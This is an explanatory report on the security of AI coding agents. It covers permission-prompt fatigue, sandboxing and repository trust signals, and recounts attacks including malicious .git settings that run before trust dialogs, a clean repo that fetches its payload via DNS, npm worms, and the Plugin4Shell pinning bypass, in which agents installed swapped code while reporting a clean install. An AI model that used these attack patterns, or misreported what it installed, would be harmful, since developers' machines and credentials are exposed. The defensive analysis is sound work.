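In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied what developers look for in a request. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then asked 115 others about the main findings; 107 of the 115 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and online forums, so people with strong views on the subject may be overrepresented.

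Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. Requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges most often make them look harder (76.6%), followed by requests they didn't expect (63.6%). A third said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees also blamed the number of requests and deadline pressure. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a harness shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

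These rules of thumb make sense for guarding against an agent's mistakes, but they are much weaker against theft. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, because reading changes nothing. Yet stealing a key requires only read access and a network connection.

More than half of the same respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%). A container that holds no sensitive data enforces the limit on data access even when the developer isn't paying attention, which a permission prompt can't do. Developers who can say in advance what they would never allow have in effect described much of the isolation they need.

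Isolation also changes how developers answer permission prompts. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they pay less attention there. This is reasonable if the environment removes the danger, as when a developer approves a deletion inside a disposable virtual machine. It is less reasonable when the sandbox has an open network and a writable project folder, because theft and tampering are still possible.

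Isolation and approval are therefore not independent layers of defence. A developer who overestimates the isolation will probably also relax the approval checks meant to back it up. For example, if Claude Code's sandbox failed to start and the developer didn't notice, they would be approving actions more freely with no boundary in place.

### What only the developer knows

Developers have information that no one else involved has. They know whether a repository came from a colleague or from a recruiter they have never met, whether the database named in a command is a test copy, and whether last night's backup worked. They also know what they meant, so they rarely have to guess whether they consented to an action. Anthropic found that when its action reviewer let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

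Developers also reject what an agent proposes when they are given something they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, before it starts work. Most of these rejections are probably about design rather than danger, but they show that people will read a plan and refuse it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

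Anthropic doesn't claim that its reviewer is better than a careful person. It wrote in its earlier post that switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually checks every action, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment shows that few people check so carefully, at least in a study environment, but it doesn't show how well the careful ones do.

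Some developers may also have shifted from approving actions to watching them. The Decoder reports that, in a study of Claude Code usage Anthropic published in February 2026, new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions and more experienced users allowed more autonomy. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Watching works well for catching an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it offers little protection against a malicious script, which can send off a key before anyone has finished reading the line that started it.

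Most of the case for leaving the judgement to developers rests on their ability to notice when the agent departs from what they wanted. A hostile package involves no such departure. The developer asked for the project to be set up, and `npm install` is the normal way to do it, so the request is expected and in scope. Checking whether an action fits the task will catch an agent that tries to delete the wrong branch, but it will miss this attack every time. Developers are well placed to judge what is at stake and what access the task needs, but much less able to judge whether the code is safe.

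### Choosing the isolation level itself

There is little direct evidence on how developers choose an isolation level. The most relevant source is a small survey in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on macOS. Of 68 people who use such agents, 26 (38.2%) run them in an isolation environment, 7 (10.3%) used to and 35 (51.5%) never have. Prasakis recruited respondents from his own professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online channels, and describes the results as anecdotal. He also built the sandbox that the survey helps to justify. A third of the respondents work in cybersecurity, so developers in general may well isolate their agents less.

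The 35 could choose several reasons, and 21 of them (60%) said they had never considered isolation. Eleven knew of no good options, and nine thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort for their use. Seven said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so the 51.5% may include some people who have some isolation. Many of those seven may not have it, though, since 87% of the agent users in the survey use Claude Code, where the sandbox is off by default.

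Most of this group, then, had never estimated the risk of working without isolation. The nine who doubted the benefit had at least weighed it against the effort, as the break-even formula does, though presumably without figures. So had the seven who gave up on isolation, six of whom said it wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common difficulties were setting up tools and logins from scratch and getting network ports to work, with eight mentions each, followed by sharing files with the host. Each of these adds to the effort of isolating a task, which a developer has to make every time but benefits from only in the rare case of an attack.

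Even people asked to decide in advance may prefer to put it off. When Yan let one group of participants set standing rules for four kinds of action, they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. With isolation, there may be no chance to decide later, because a malicious script can do its damage during the first command.

Prasakis didn't ask whether people change the isolation level between tasks. The 82.2% in Salerno and colleagues' survey describes how isolation affects approvals, not how anyone chose it. None of these studies measured which level developers chose for each project in a mix of harmless and hostile ones.

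## Judging an unfamiliar repository by how it looks

A developer who can't tell whether a stranger's code is safe still has to decide whether to run it. Most developers rely largely on context, such as who wrote the code and how many other people use it, instead of reading the code itself.

Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting code in the wild*, surveyed 285 developers who work in the programming language Rust. Only 24% said they always or often review the changes in a dependency before adding or updating it. But 51% said the contributors' reputation always or often affects how carefully they review a change, and 50% said the same about knowing the contributors' earlier work. Of 185 answers to an open question about other factors, 52 mentioned popularity and 19 mentioned code quality.

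These respondents are probably more careful than most developers, since Hamer and colleagues contacted only people who had collaborated with at least five others on widely used Rust packages. Their reasons for not reading the code were mostly practical. A project can have hundreds of dependencies, and a few respondents thought malicious code was too rare to justify the effort. Many skim instead, for example by reading the changelog, the summary of what is new in a version. The people who made the changes usually write the changelog too, so they won't mention a back door they added.

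Developers often don't know whose reputation they are relying on. In a survey by Hamer and colleagues, only 29% of respondents always or often look at who wrote and reviewed a change. The researchers also showed each respondent ten contributors and asked how well they knew them. In 1,375 cases, project records showed that the respondent and the contributor had edited the same file within 30 days of each other or that one had reviewed the other's code. Respondents remembered working with the contributor in 18% of these cases and had never heard of them in 41%. Developers who forget people they have worked with are unlikely to notice when an unfamiliar name belongs to an impostor.

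Reading more code might not solve the problem. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports a discussion among 12 practitioners from nine companies, none of whom could name a good way to detect malicious commits (a commit is one recorded change to a project). They fall back on human review but consider it error-prone, partly because a commit can look harmless alone and do damage only in combination with others. One participant compared the task to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop, and which no program can solve in every case. The comparison implies that no detector can be perfect, but an imperfect one could still be useful.

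This is expert opinion rather than a measured catch rate. Measuring one would require planting malicious changes among ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewers found, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (Vu, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) tested automated scanners this way, running six open-source tools on malicious and harmless packages. Most raised many false alarms and seldom caught real malware.

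### How much a reassuring sign is worth

The recruiter's coding test from earlier shows how strong a reassuring sign would have to be. Suppose again that 1 in 100 such tests is hostile and that isolation is worthwhile above 1 in 3,000. For a sign $s$, such as a long commit history, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a test showing it is hostile:

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile} \mid s)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{hostile})}{P(s \mid \text{harmless})}$$

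The odds that a test is hostile start at 1 to 99 and would have to fall to about 1 to 3,000. So the sign must be about 30 times as common among harmless tests as among hostile ones. If 90% of harmless tests have it, at most about 3% of hostile ones can have it.

Few visible signs are likely to be that good, because attackers choose how their repositories look. If 60% of harmless tests and 40% of hostile ones have a plausible history, finding such a history lowers the probability of an attack from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 150, which is still 20 times the break-even point.

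GitHub stars are the easiest sign to fake. Users click a star to bookmark or endorse a repository, and sellers offer stars in bulk. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's activity records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that gave stars in suspicious patterns. Six million is an estimate, since the records can't prove that anyone paid for a particular star. Fake stars surged in 2024, and most of them promoted short-lived repositories that spread malware or phishing. A high star count is therefore weak evidence that a new and unfamiliar project is safe. A low count isn't evidence either way in a recruiter's test, because an honest company has no reason to collect stars for its coding exercise.

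Real popularity is better evidence, but it doesn't show that anybody has read the code. In the 1,644 popular Rust packages that Hamer and colleagues examined, someone other than the author had reviewed only 53% of commits. In 32 answers to the survey, respondents said they trusted the ecosystem's projects, community and tools to keep users safe, and some respondents warned that this trust may be misplaced. A large number of users makes it more likely that someone will notice harm after a release, though not in time for the first people to install it.

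A long commit history can be faked, even though it seems to record months of work. Git, the program that keeps the history, accepts any author name and date, and a repository's owner can rewrite past entries. An attacker can also copy a real project with its history and add one change.

A malicious repository can belong to a real developer and have a mostly genuine history. Securitricks' *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* (2026) describes a North Korea-aligned group that infected developers' machines, added hidden code to the victims' projects and altered the Git history to conceal it. Elastic, a software company with a security research team, found that some people had taken coding tests and published them on GitHub without realizing they were infected. Checking for recently created accounts is sensible advice against simpler fakes, but it could easily miss both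 cases.

### XZ Utils and the trusted maintainer

The maintainer's record should be the most reliable sign, because it takes years of useful work to build, but a patient attacker can still build one. An attacker contributed to XZ Utils, a data-compression library that many Linux systems include, for about two years before adding a backdoor.

Vu and colleagues recount that a GitHub user called JiaT75 made a first, uneventful commit to XZ Utils in 2021. The project was short of help, and JiaT75 later became a maintainer who could approve changes and publish releases. JiaT75 used that power to insert a back door into two released versions. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in 2024. Rahman and colleagues say the discovery was accidental and came before the affected versions had spread widely. If the back door had reached the stable versions of the major Linux distributions, it could have given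 the attacker access to a huge number of machines.

Someone assessing XZ Utils shortly before the backdoor was discovered would have found a widely used library with a long history and a maintainer, JiaT75, with about two years of ordinary contributions. All of this was accurate, but none of it showed what JiaT75 intended. Hamer and colleagues recommend a badge for reputable contributors, calculated from their links with other developers. Such a badge would help against throwaway accounts, but JiaT75 might well have earned one.

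A maintainer's long record of real work is good evidence that they are not an ordinary attacker. Vu and colleagues point out that attackers have published thousands of malicious packages, and that these often rely on tricks that take much less effort, such as a name that differs from a popular package's by a letter or two. Few attackers will spend years on a disguise to get into one developer's laptop. The record is poor evidence against a patient attacker, who has the most to gain from the projects that everyone trusts. It also doesn't show whether somebody has since stolen the maintainer's account.

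The participants in Rahman and colleagues' discussion also made the opposite point, that a lack of reputation doesn't imply bad intent, because every honest developer starts without one. That is a good reason not to accuse newcomers, but when choosing an isolation level, a false alarm only means spending the time to run a harmless project in a container. So it makes sense to raise the isolation level after a bad sign and to be much slower to lower it after a good one. Attackers can remove bad signs, but some won't notice them or bother to.

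### The question VS Code asks

In June 2021, VS Code began leaving the whole judgement to its users through a single question. When someone opened a new folder, a dialog asked whether they trusted the people who wrote its files. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code's 'Workspace Trust' Can Restrict Automatic Code Execution* (2021), answering yes allowed the project's tasks to run, turned on debugging, applied all of the project's settings and enabled all extensions. Tasks are commands stored in the project, often for building or testing it, and some can start as soon as the folder opens.

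In *Workspace Trust*, Dias (2021) explained why the VS Code team wanted one question at the start to replace the editor's separate warnings. Many of the editor's features can run code from a project, including some that seem passive, such as tools that check code for style errors. The team had been adding a warning for each risk as people reported it, which Dias compared to Whack-a-Mole. Users saw several slightly different prompts, none of which covered the whole project.

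The question is about authors because VS Code can't determine whether code is malicious or where it came from. Dias argued that the user does know, for example, whether the code is their own, their company's, a friend's, or from a random person on the internet, whose code they should definitely not trust.

The team had first tried a less intrusive design, in which new folders opened with the risky features off and a small notice let users grant trust when they were ready. In tests, people overlooked the notice, assumed they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. The team therefore switched to a dialog that users had to answer before doing anything else. To make it appear less often, they added an option to trust the parent folder and everything inside it. This works well for developers who keep unfamiliar projects elsewhere, but those who keep everything in one folder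 and trust it would never see the dialog there again, even for a stranger's code.

Answering no opens the folder in Restricted Mode. According to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*, this mode now disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, some project settings, and extensions that have not declared support for it. Users can still read and edit files. Like the permission modes, Restricted Mode is not an isolation level. If the developer runs `npm test` in a terminal outside the editor, the project's code runs with full access. A malicious extension can also ignore the mode.

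The same page says it is usually safe to trust repositories from well-known GitHub organizations, such as Microsoft and Docker. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for reading and editing code, but it is another judgement by reputation, and the June attack on packages under a Red Hat name showed how that can fail.

### What the job candidates saw

When Dias wrote, the team knew of no attacks on users through VS Code. The best-documented attacks since then are part of a campaign that researchers call Contagious Interview and attribute to North Korea. Microsoft (2026) dates the campaign back to at least December 2022.

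The victim, a software developer, hears from a recruiter who claims to work for a cryptocurrency trading firm or an AI company. A technical conversation may follow, then an assignment and follow-up messages, as in a real hiring process. The assignment is a project on GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket. One such project posed as a blockchain game. In a separate report, Microsoft describes malicious repositories that looked like ordinary projects in Next.js, a popular framework for building websites.

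In some cases the recruiter tells the candidate to run the project, and the malicious code starts without a trust prompt. In others, the candidate opens the folder in VS Code and accepts the trust prompt. VS Code then automatically runs a task from the project that downloads a back door, while to the candidate the coding test appears to open normally. Xhaflaire (2026), in *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code*, a report for the security company Jamf, found that on Macs the task's command hid its output and kept running if the victim closed the editor.

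The interview misled these candidates more than anything in the repository did. By the time they had to say in the dialog whether they trusted the authors, they had exchanged messages with people who seemed to be the authors or their colleagues. In Dias's terms, the sender no longer seemed like a random person on the internet. A candidate could therefore think carefully about the question and still answer it wrongly. Candidates also had an obvious reason not to refuse, because they couldn't finish the coding test without running the code, and Microsoft points out that they are highly motivated and short of time.

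In September 2026, authorities in Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States published figures on WaterPlum, their name for the group behind these fake interviews. TechSpot's *Hackers use fake coding tests to infect 30,000 devices* reports that the group had compromised more than 30,000 devices and more than 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets and stolen at least $10.71 million. Fadilpašić (2026), in *North Korean 'Contagious Interview' gang hits 30,000 businesses across the world*, reports victims in 100 countries. His headline counts businesses, whereas TechSpot counts devices, and one business can own many. Neither article reports how many victims clicked through a trust dialog.

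The attackers took less than 360 dollars per device on average, far below the 50,000-dollar loss assumed earlier for a successful attack. But that average leaves out the time spent replacing keys and any damage to employers, whose source code and cloud accounts may be accessible from an infected laptop. A developer with no wallet or work credentials on the machine could reasonably assume a loss much smaller than 50,000 dollars.

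Microsoft advises companies to review any repository that a recruiter sends before running it, and to do coding tests in an isolated environment such as a disposable virtual machine. The virtual machine is the better protection because it works even if the candidate notices nothing suspicious in the code. Recent versions of OtterCookie, the back door that Microsoft sees most often in this campaign, scramble their text and logic to make them hard to read.

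Running the project once in a virtual machine before moving it to a laptop is not a good substitute for doing the whole test in isolation. OtterCookie can check whether it is running in a virtual machine, so it could behave differently there. A candidate who sees nothing odd in the trial run has learned very little about what the project will do on the laptop.

### Who was to blame

Xhaflaire's report, published on January 20, 2026, started an argument on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team defended the dialog in the thread, which Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* summarizes.

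Imms argued that the attack gets past the protection designed to stop it. VS Code can run code from a folder to offer features such as compiling, testing and working with agents, but it warns users first. Anyone in doubt can decline and use Restricted Mode. Imms wrote that at some point it is "really on the user" not to dismiss a giant warning and claim to trust something they don't. He keeps his own safe projects in one trusted folder and puts unfamiliar ones in another, where he decides case by case whether to trust each one.

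Critics replied that many people click through the warning without understanding it. One had used VS Code for years and still didn't know exactly what Restricted Mode was. Another thought the warning that VS Code "may automatically execute files" read like boilerplate. A user could easily take it for a formality, because opening a folder in most programs only displays what is in it. A security researcher wanted a specific warning whenever a project contains a tasks file, especially one that hides the evidence that it has run.

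Imms answered that "may" is accurate, because extensions can also run code and VS Code can't determine in advance what they will do. The team was already planning to change the default for automatic tasks, but he warned that a user who trusts a malicious folder would still be vulnerable. He was right, because a candidate who has accepted the dialog will soon run the project anyway, and the malicious code can be in the program itself. A warning about tasks would have exposed only one of the attackers' methods.

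The critics have the better case on what users can know. The dialog appeared before users had seen any files, so they had to rely on what they knew about the sender, which the fake recruiters had falsified. Restricted Mode works well for someone who only wants to read the code, but a candidate who has to run it only postpones the decision by declining. The dialog didn't offer a way to run the project without giving it access to the rest of the machine. Imms agreed that sandboxing was needed and said users could turn on an early version, which is still off by default.

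Imms conceded that people often open a folder just to make a small edit or look at a log, and suggested opening some locations, such as temporary folders, in Restricted Mode without asking. He very much doubted that VS Code would ever open everything that way, because it would confuse users and change the product too much. Five months later, VS Code came close to doing so with version 1.126, released on June 24. New folders now open in Restricted Mode with a banner across the top, and the dialog no longer appears at the start unless the user turns it back on. According to *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026), users can now look through the code before deciding whether to trust it. The release also removed a button that trusted the entire parent folder, because people could easily click it by mistake. Zed also opens new projects in its own restricted mode.

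The new default should help anyone who only wants to read, since they are never asked whether to trust the folder. It probably does less for the job candidate, who still has to trust the folder to finish the test. The candidate can now read the code first, but most developers don't, and those who do may miss a well-hidden back door. The change also brings back much of the design that failed in the 2021 tests. If users again think the editor is broken, some will click "Trust" to fix it.

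### Trusting the folder to get an agent

Developers who work with agents have an extra reason to click "Trust", because agents don't run in VS Code's Restricted Mode. VS Code advises leaving a folder restricted until a person has reviewed the project for malicious content, but the developer can't ask VS Code's agent to help with that review without first trusting the folder, which also turns on tasks, debugging and extensions. Someone who opens a stranger's project to have an agent set it up and run its tests has practically decided to trust it before looking at anything.

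Opening the project in a disposable container or virtual machine with no credentials avoids most of this problem, because misplaced trust does little harm there. VS Code skips its trust prompt when it connects to a running Docker container or to GitHub's cloud development environment, on the grounds that users should already have a high level of trust in these environments. But a trustworthy environment can still contain untrustworthy code, and any keys in the container are then exposed without the user having been asked whether to trust its authors.

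## When the code that runs is not the code that was judged

A developer who correctly judges a repository harmless has judged only the files that were there at the time, and an agent may run different ones later. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers into 17 categories and found only two mainly about this problem. Rashidi argues that many attacks through MCP servers are the same problem under another name.

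The order can also be reversed, so that the code runs before anyone has checked it.

### Code that runs before the question

Git reads some of its settings from a file in the repository's `.git` folder. One setting, meant to speed up large projects, names a program that Git starts whenever it looks for changed files. Coding agents call Git in the background to find out which branch they are on and what has changed, often as soon as they open a folder. If an attacker wrote the setting, the check for changes starts the attacker's program.

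On September 1, 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws of this type in seven command-line agents. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the attacker's program ran with the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without a permission prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user had accepted the trust dialog, and in Qwen Code, before the user had logged in. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) compiles the vendors' responses, which varied widely.

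| Agent | Vendor's response | State on September 1, 2026 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Codex, from OpenAI | Published three vulnerability records | Fixed |
| goose | Acknowledged the flaw and received a vulnerability record | Fixed |
| Cursor | Closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed |
| Claude Code, from Anthropic | Closed both reports as duplicates | One route fixed, one open |
| Qwen Code, from Alibaba | Accepted the report | Open |
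| Grok Build, from xAI | Closed it as a duplicate of a report it had labelled "informative" | Open |
| Hermes Agent | No assessment after six contacts | Open |

Five of Manifold's reports came back as duplicates, so other people had already found the same holes, and attackers could have found them too.

VS Code had the same weakness and fixed it in 2021 by not running Git until the user trusts the folder. Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code in November 2025, but Manifold found the old behaviour again in a version from June 2026. Paddo explains that Anthropic's newer fix removes dangerous settings each time Claude Code calls Git. Every new feature that calls Git needs the same precaution, and the feature behind the route still open in September lacked it. VS Code's approach seems sturdier because the check has to be right in only one place.

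An ordinary clone doesn't copy these settings, so the attacker has to deliver the repository as files, for example in a zip archive or on a shared drive. This excludes most everyday downloads, but a recruiter or a client could easily send a project that way. Cloning doesn't fully protect users, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes another flaw, published by Manifold in August, that let a cloned repository run commands through Cursor's command-line agent before Cursor asked whether the user trusted it. The commands ran outside the sandbox even if the user had turned it on. Cursor fixed the early execution three days after the report but published no advisory to warn users that older versions were dangerous.

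These flaws bypass every judge inside the harness. The code runs before the agent has read anything and before the developer has answered the trust dialog, so refusing would come too late. An action reviewer wouldn't catch it either, because it examines what the model proposes, and here the harness itself called Git. Even after trusting a folder, a developer may have no chance to supervise what follows. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines code that can run after that decision but before the developer has typed a request.

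Running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine with no personal credentials would have limited the harm. Manifold advises inspecting the Git settings of any repository that arrives as files before starting an agent, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*. This is worth doing only for someone who can recognize a setting that names a program for Git to run.

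### A clean repository that fetches the harmful part

eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes an attack that Mozilla's 0DIN team demonstrated on June 25, 2026. The repository contained no malware, but Claude Code's routine set-up steps gave an attacker control of the developer's machine.

The agent hits an error while setting up the project and has to run an initialization script to fix it. The script looks up a record in the domain name system (DNS), the directory programs use to find internet addresses. The attacker controls that record and has stored the harmful program there, which the script downloads and runs. Falcon Internet quotes 0DIN as explaining that Claude Code decided to fix an error and never decided to open a shell.

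This defeats any person, scanner or agent that judges the project before it runs by reading the repository. ThreatCluster, which summarizes security news, calls detection by scanners and human reviewers nearly impossible. That may be too strong, since a careful reader could object to any script that runs whatever an outside server returns. But many legitimate installers download and run programs, so a scanner that flagged every such script would raise many false alarms. The attacker can also keep the record harmless until the review is over, so that a trial run wouldn't reveal anything.

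0DIN recommends treating automated set-up steps as untrusted code and requiring a person to approve them explicitly. Treating them as untrusted is sound, but requiring approval looks like a weak safeguard. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the plainly dangerous commands, and running a project's own initialization script looks entirely normal.

Limits on the network would do more. If a sandbox allows connections only to approved domains, the attacker's program shouldn't be able to connect back to the attacker. If the sandbox also restricts DNS lookups, the program may never arrive. Removing credentials from the environment would reduce what the attacker could take if the connection succeeded. 0DIN's proof of concept shows that the attack can work but not how often it would, and ThreatCluster's summary mentions no known use by criminals.

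### A trusted package that turns malicious

In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 packages on npm. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the malware searched a developer's machine for GitHub tokens and cloud keys and sent them to the attacker. It then logged in to npm as that developer, inserted its code into other packages and published the infected versions. Anyone who installed one of those could become the next source. The infected packages included some published by the security company CrowdStrike, according to CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

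Judging by reputation fails here, as it did with the Red Hat packages. A program that checks only a package's name and source would approve the infected version too.

Projects that stayed on older versions were safe until they updated. CISA told organizations to return to "known safe releases" from before September 16, 2025. CERT/CC says the security company Socket disclosed the attack on September 15, so some malicious releases must have come out before the cut-off, and the date alone was not enough to identify a safe release.

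In November 2025, WASOC's *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (2025), an advisory from Western Australia's government, warned of an apparently evolved version of the malware that ran during installation. npm's newer default on installation scripts should stop that route. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, summarizes the most recent comparable case, an intrusion at a software provider that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over an active session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a poisoned Python package that stole access tokens and source code. The attacker next released Shai-Hulud, which spread through about 100 of the provider's internal repositories and poisoned a package published under the provider's name.

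Code is only as trustworthy as the accounts that can change it. This applies even to a company's own repositories, which most of its developers would put in the lowest risk category, usually correctly. Trent adds that related malware writes start-up commands into the settings of Claude Code and VS Code, so that it runs again when a session starts or a folder opens. These commands can remain after the developer removes the infected package. A folder that was safe to open last month may therefore be unsafe today, even though the developer's own code hasn't changed.

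Keeping publishing tokens and cloud keys out of the environment where packages are installed would have reduced the developer's losses and left the malware without a login it could use to infect other people's packages.

### An approved version that is not the one delivered

Plugins and skills extend what an agent can do. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. Plugin marketplaces used pinning to guard against trusted code changing later. In pinning, someone reviews one snapshot of the code, and the marketplace records its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies that snapshot. The agent is then supposed to install only that snapshot.

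On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR published a way around pinning. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* shows that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned snapshot but never checked what they had received. As Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell*, Git lets people give a branch (a named line of development) almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash. When a name matches both a branch and a snapshot, Git picks the branch. So whoever controlled a plugin's repository could name a branch after the approved hash and put different code in it. The agent installed that code and reported a clean installation of the approved version. Gemini CLI had a variant of the same flaw.

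Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, according to Trent, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless plugin without the user doing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed the flaw. As of Constantin's September 21 article, Microsoft had not fixed it, and Google said it wouldn't because it was retiring Gemini CLI.

The flaw bypasses review by the marketplace and by companies that review and pin plugins themselves. AIR argues that no marketplace can fully fix this, because the agent turns the hash into files on the disk. AIR benefits from that conclusion because it sells its own marketplace, which it says was unaffected, but its reasoning is sound. The fix is a single check in which the agent compares the code it received with the pinned hash and stops if they differ.

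Pinning can also miss some of the code that runs, even when it works as intended. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* describes a code-formatting skill whose helper script depends on a package controlled by the attacker. The script doesn't specify a version, so each run downloads the latest one. Both the script and the package are harmless when a reviewer checks them. Months later the attacker publishes a malicious version of the package, and the next run of the unchanged, approved script installs it. SafeDep didn't publish a malicious version, since the harmless one was enough to show how the attack would work.

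*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that no review at installation can catch malicious code that doesn't exist yet. A reviewer can still refuse a skill because a package's version number is missing, which is much easier to check than whether the package's author is honest.

Li and colleagues trace the wider problem to users approving a skill's identity rather than a particular version of its contents, so a modified skill keeps the permissions the user gave the original. Taking a bad skill off the marketplace also doesn't remove it from users' machines. In July 2026, a campaign of malicious skills accumulated more than 1.7 million installations. The hosting platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of being told, but copies remained in other repositories and with people who had already installed them.

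### Isolating before opening, pinning and waiting

Because of the Git flaws, isolation has to begin before the editor or agent opens the repository. The developer should create the container or virtual machine first, put the repository into it, and then start the editor or agent there. A harness's built-in shell sandbox is not a substitute, because it starts after the harness has opened the folder and doesn't cover the harness's own calls to Git. Isolation is also the only measure that helps in all of these cases, since it doesn't depend on knowing in advance which code is harmful.

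Pinning takes little effort and is mostly automatic for ordinary packages. A project's list of dependencies often accepts a range of versions, such as any 2.x release, so two installations a day apart can bring in different code. A lockfile records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, and usually a hash of each one's contents. If an attacker replaces the contents without changing the version number, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails. bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth* notes that this stops tampering but doesn't protect against a package that was already malicious when the developer first installed it.

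Pins need to cover plugins, skills and the packages their scripts download, as well as the project's own dependencies. Red Hat (2026) warns that someone who reinstalls an unpinned Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on its default branch at the time. An agent can also undo the protection by accident. If a version conflict breaks the build, an obvious fix is to delete the lockfile and generate a new one, which replaces every approved version.

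A waiting period deals with new releases, which pinning only postpones. Let $q$ be the probability that a new release is malicious, and let $u(w)$ be the share of malicious releases that nobody has exposed after $w$ days. A developer who waits $w$ days and skips any release exposed by then faces a probability of roughly

$$q \times u(w)$$

In the earlier example of updating packages on a machine with production credentials, isolation was worthwhile above a probability of 1 in 15,000. Suppose 1 in 5,000 updates is malicious. If waiting three days exposes 80% of malicious releases, the risk falls to 1 in 25,000 and isolation is no longer worthwhile. If it exposes only half, the risk is 1 in 10,000 and isolation is still worthwhile. The back door in XZ Utils went unnoticed for about a month, and nobody can know how long the next attack will take to discover, so a waiting period is a poor reason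 to put the credentials back.

Waiting depends partly on other people installing the bad release first, but security companies also scan many new packages as they appear and can find malware without becoming its victims. A bigger problem is that a delay leaves known vulnerabilities open for longer, which is why Dependabot exempts security fixes from its three-day default. Waiting is also useless against a payload that the attacker serves to a single victim, as in 0DIN's demonstration, because nobody else will see it. *Dune-Inspired Malware Creating Supply Chain Havoc* quotes advice to combine an "incubation period" with locked versions and strict network controls, which would cover more of these cases than any one measure alone.

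### When to judge again

A judgement made at the start of a project should expire when something it relied on changes. For a coding agent, the main events are these:

- New code arrives from outside, for example when the developer downloads the latest commits or opens a stranger's pull request.
- A file that starts programs or instructs the agent changes. This includes Git settings, hooks, editor tasks and standing instructions such as `CLAUDE.md`.
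- The lockfile changes, or the agent wants to add a package.
- A plugin, skill or MCP server is updated, or the harness is. Claude Code's Git problem came back in an ordinary new version.
- A set-up step tries to contact an address that isn't on the approved list, or a command fails in the sandbox and the agent proposes to run it outside.
- The environment gains access to something, such as a cloud login that the developer adds halfway through to get a test working.
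- Someone publishes a warning about a package or plugin in use, or the project gets a new owner.

A developer who had to reconsider the whole project after each of these changes would soon be approving by reflex again. A program can detect most of them without understanding the code. It can compare hashes of the relevant files before each session and refuse to start the agent outside isolation if any have changed. The developer then has to review only the differences, which are much smaller than the whole project.

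Permissions can also expire automatically. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that gives an agent permission for one subtask and withdraws it as soon as the subtask ends. In most harnesses, a rule created by "don't ask again" doesn't expire this way.

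## Asking the agent to check a project before installing it

An agent that sets up a project already reads its README and list of dependencies, and it can probably recall more package names and past attacks than the developer can. Judging the project at the same time would add almost no work. Two experiments in the summer of 2026 measured how far agents do this without being asked.

### Set-up instructions that an attacker has edited

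Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, gave agents small Python projects in which an attacker had altered only ordinary project files, such as the README, the list of dependencies or the build instructions. They asked the agents to read the files, install the dependencies and confirm that the main module loads, and didn't mention security.

The evaluation used twelve scenarios in five classes and nine configurations, each pairing one of four harnesses with a model. Claude Code ran three Claude models, Copilot's command-line agent ran two of the same three, Codex ran three OpenAI models, and Cursor picked a model automatically. The configurations covered seven models, counting Cursor's automatic choice as one.

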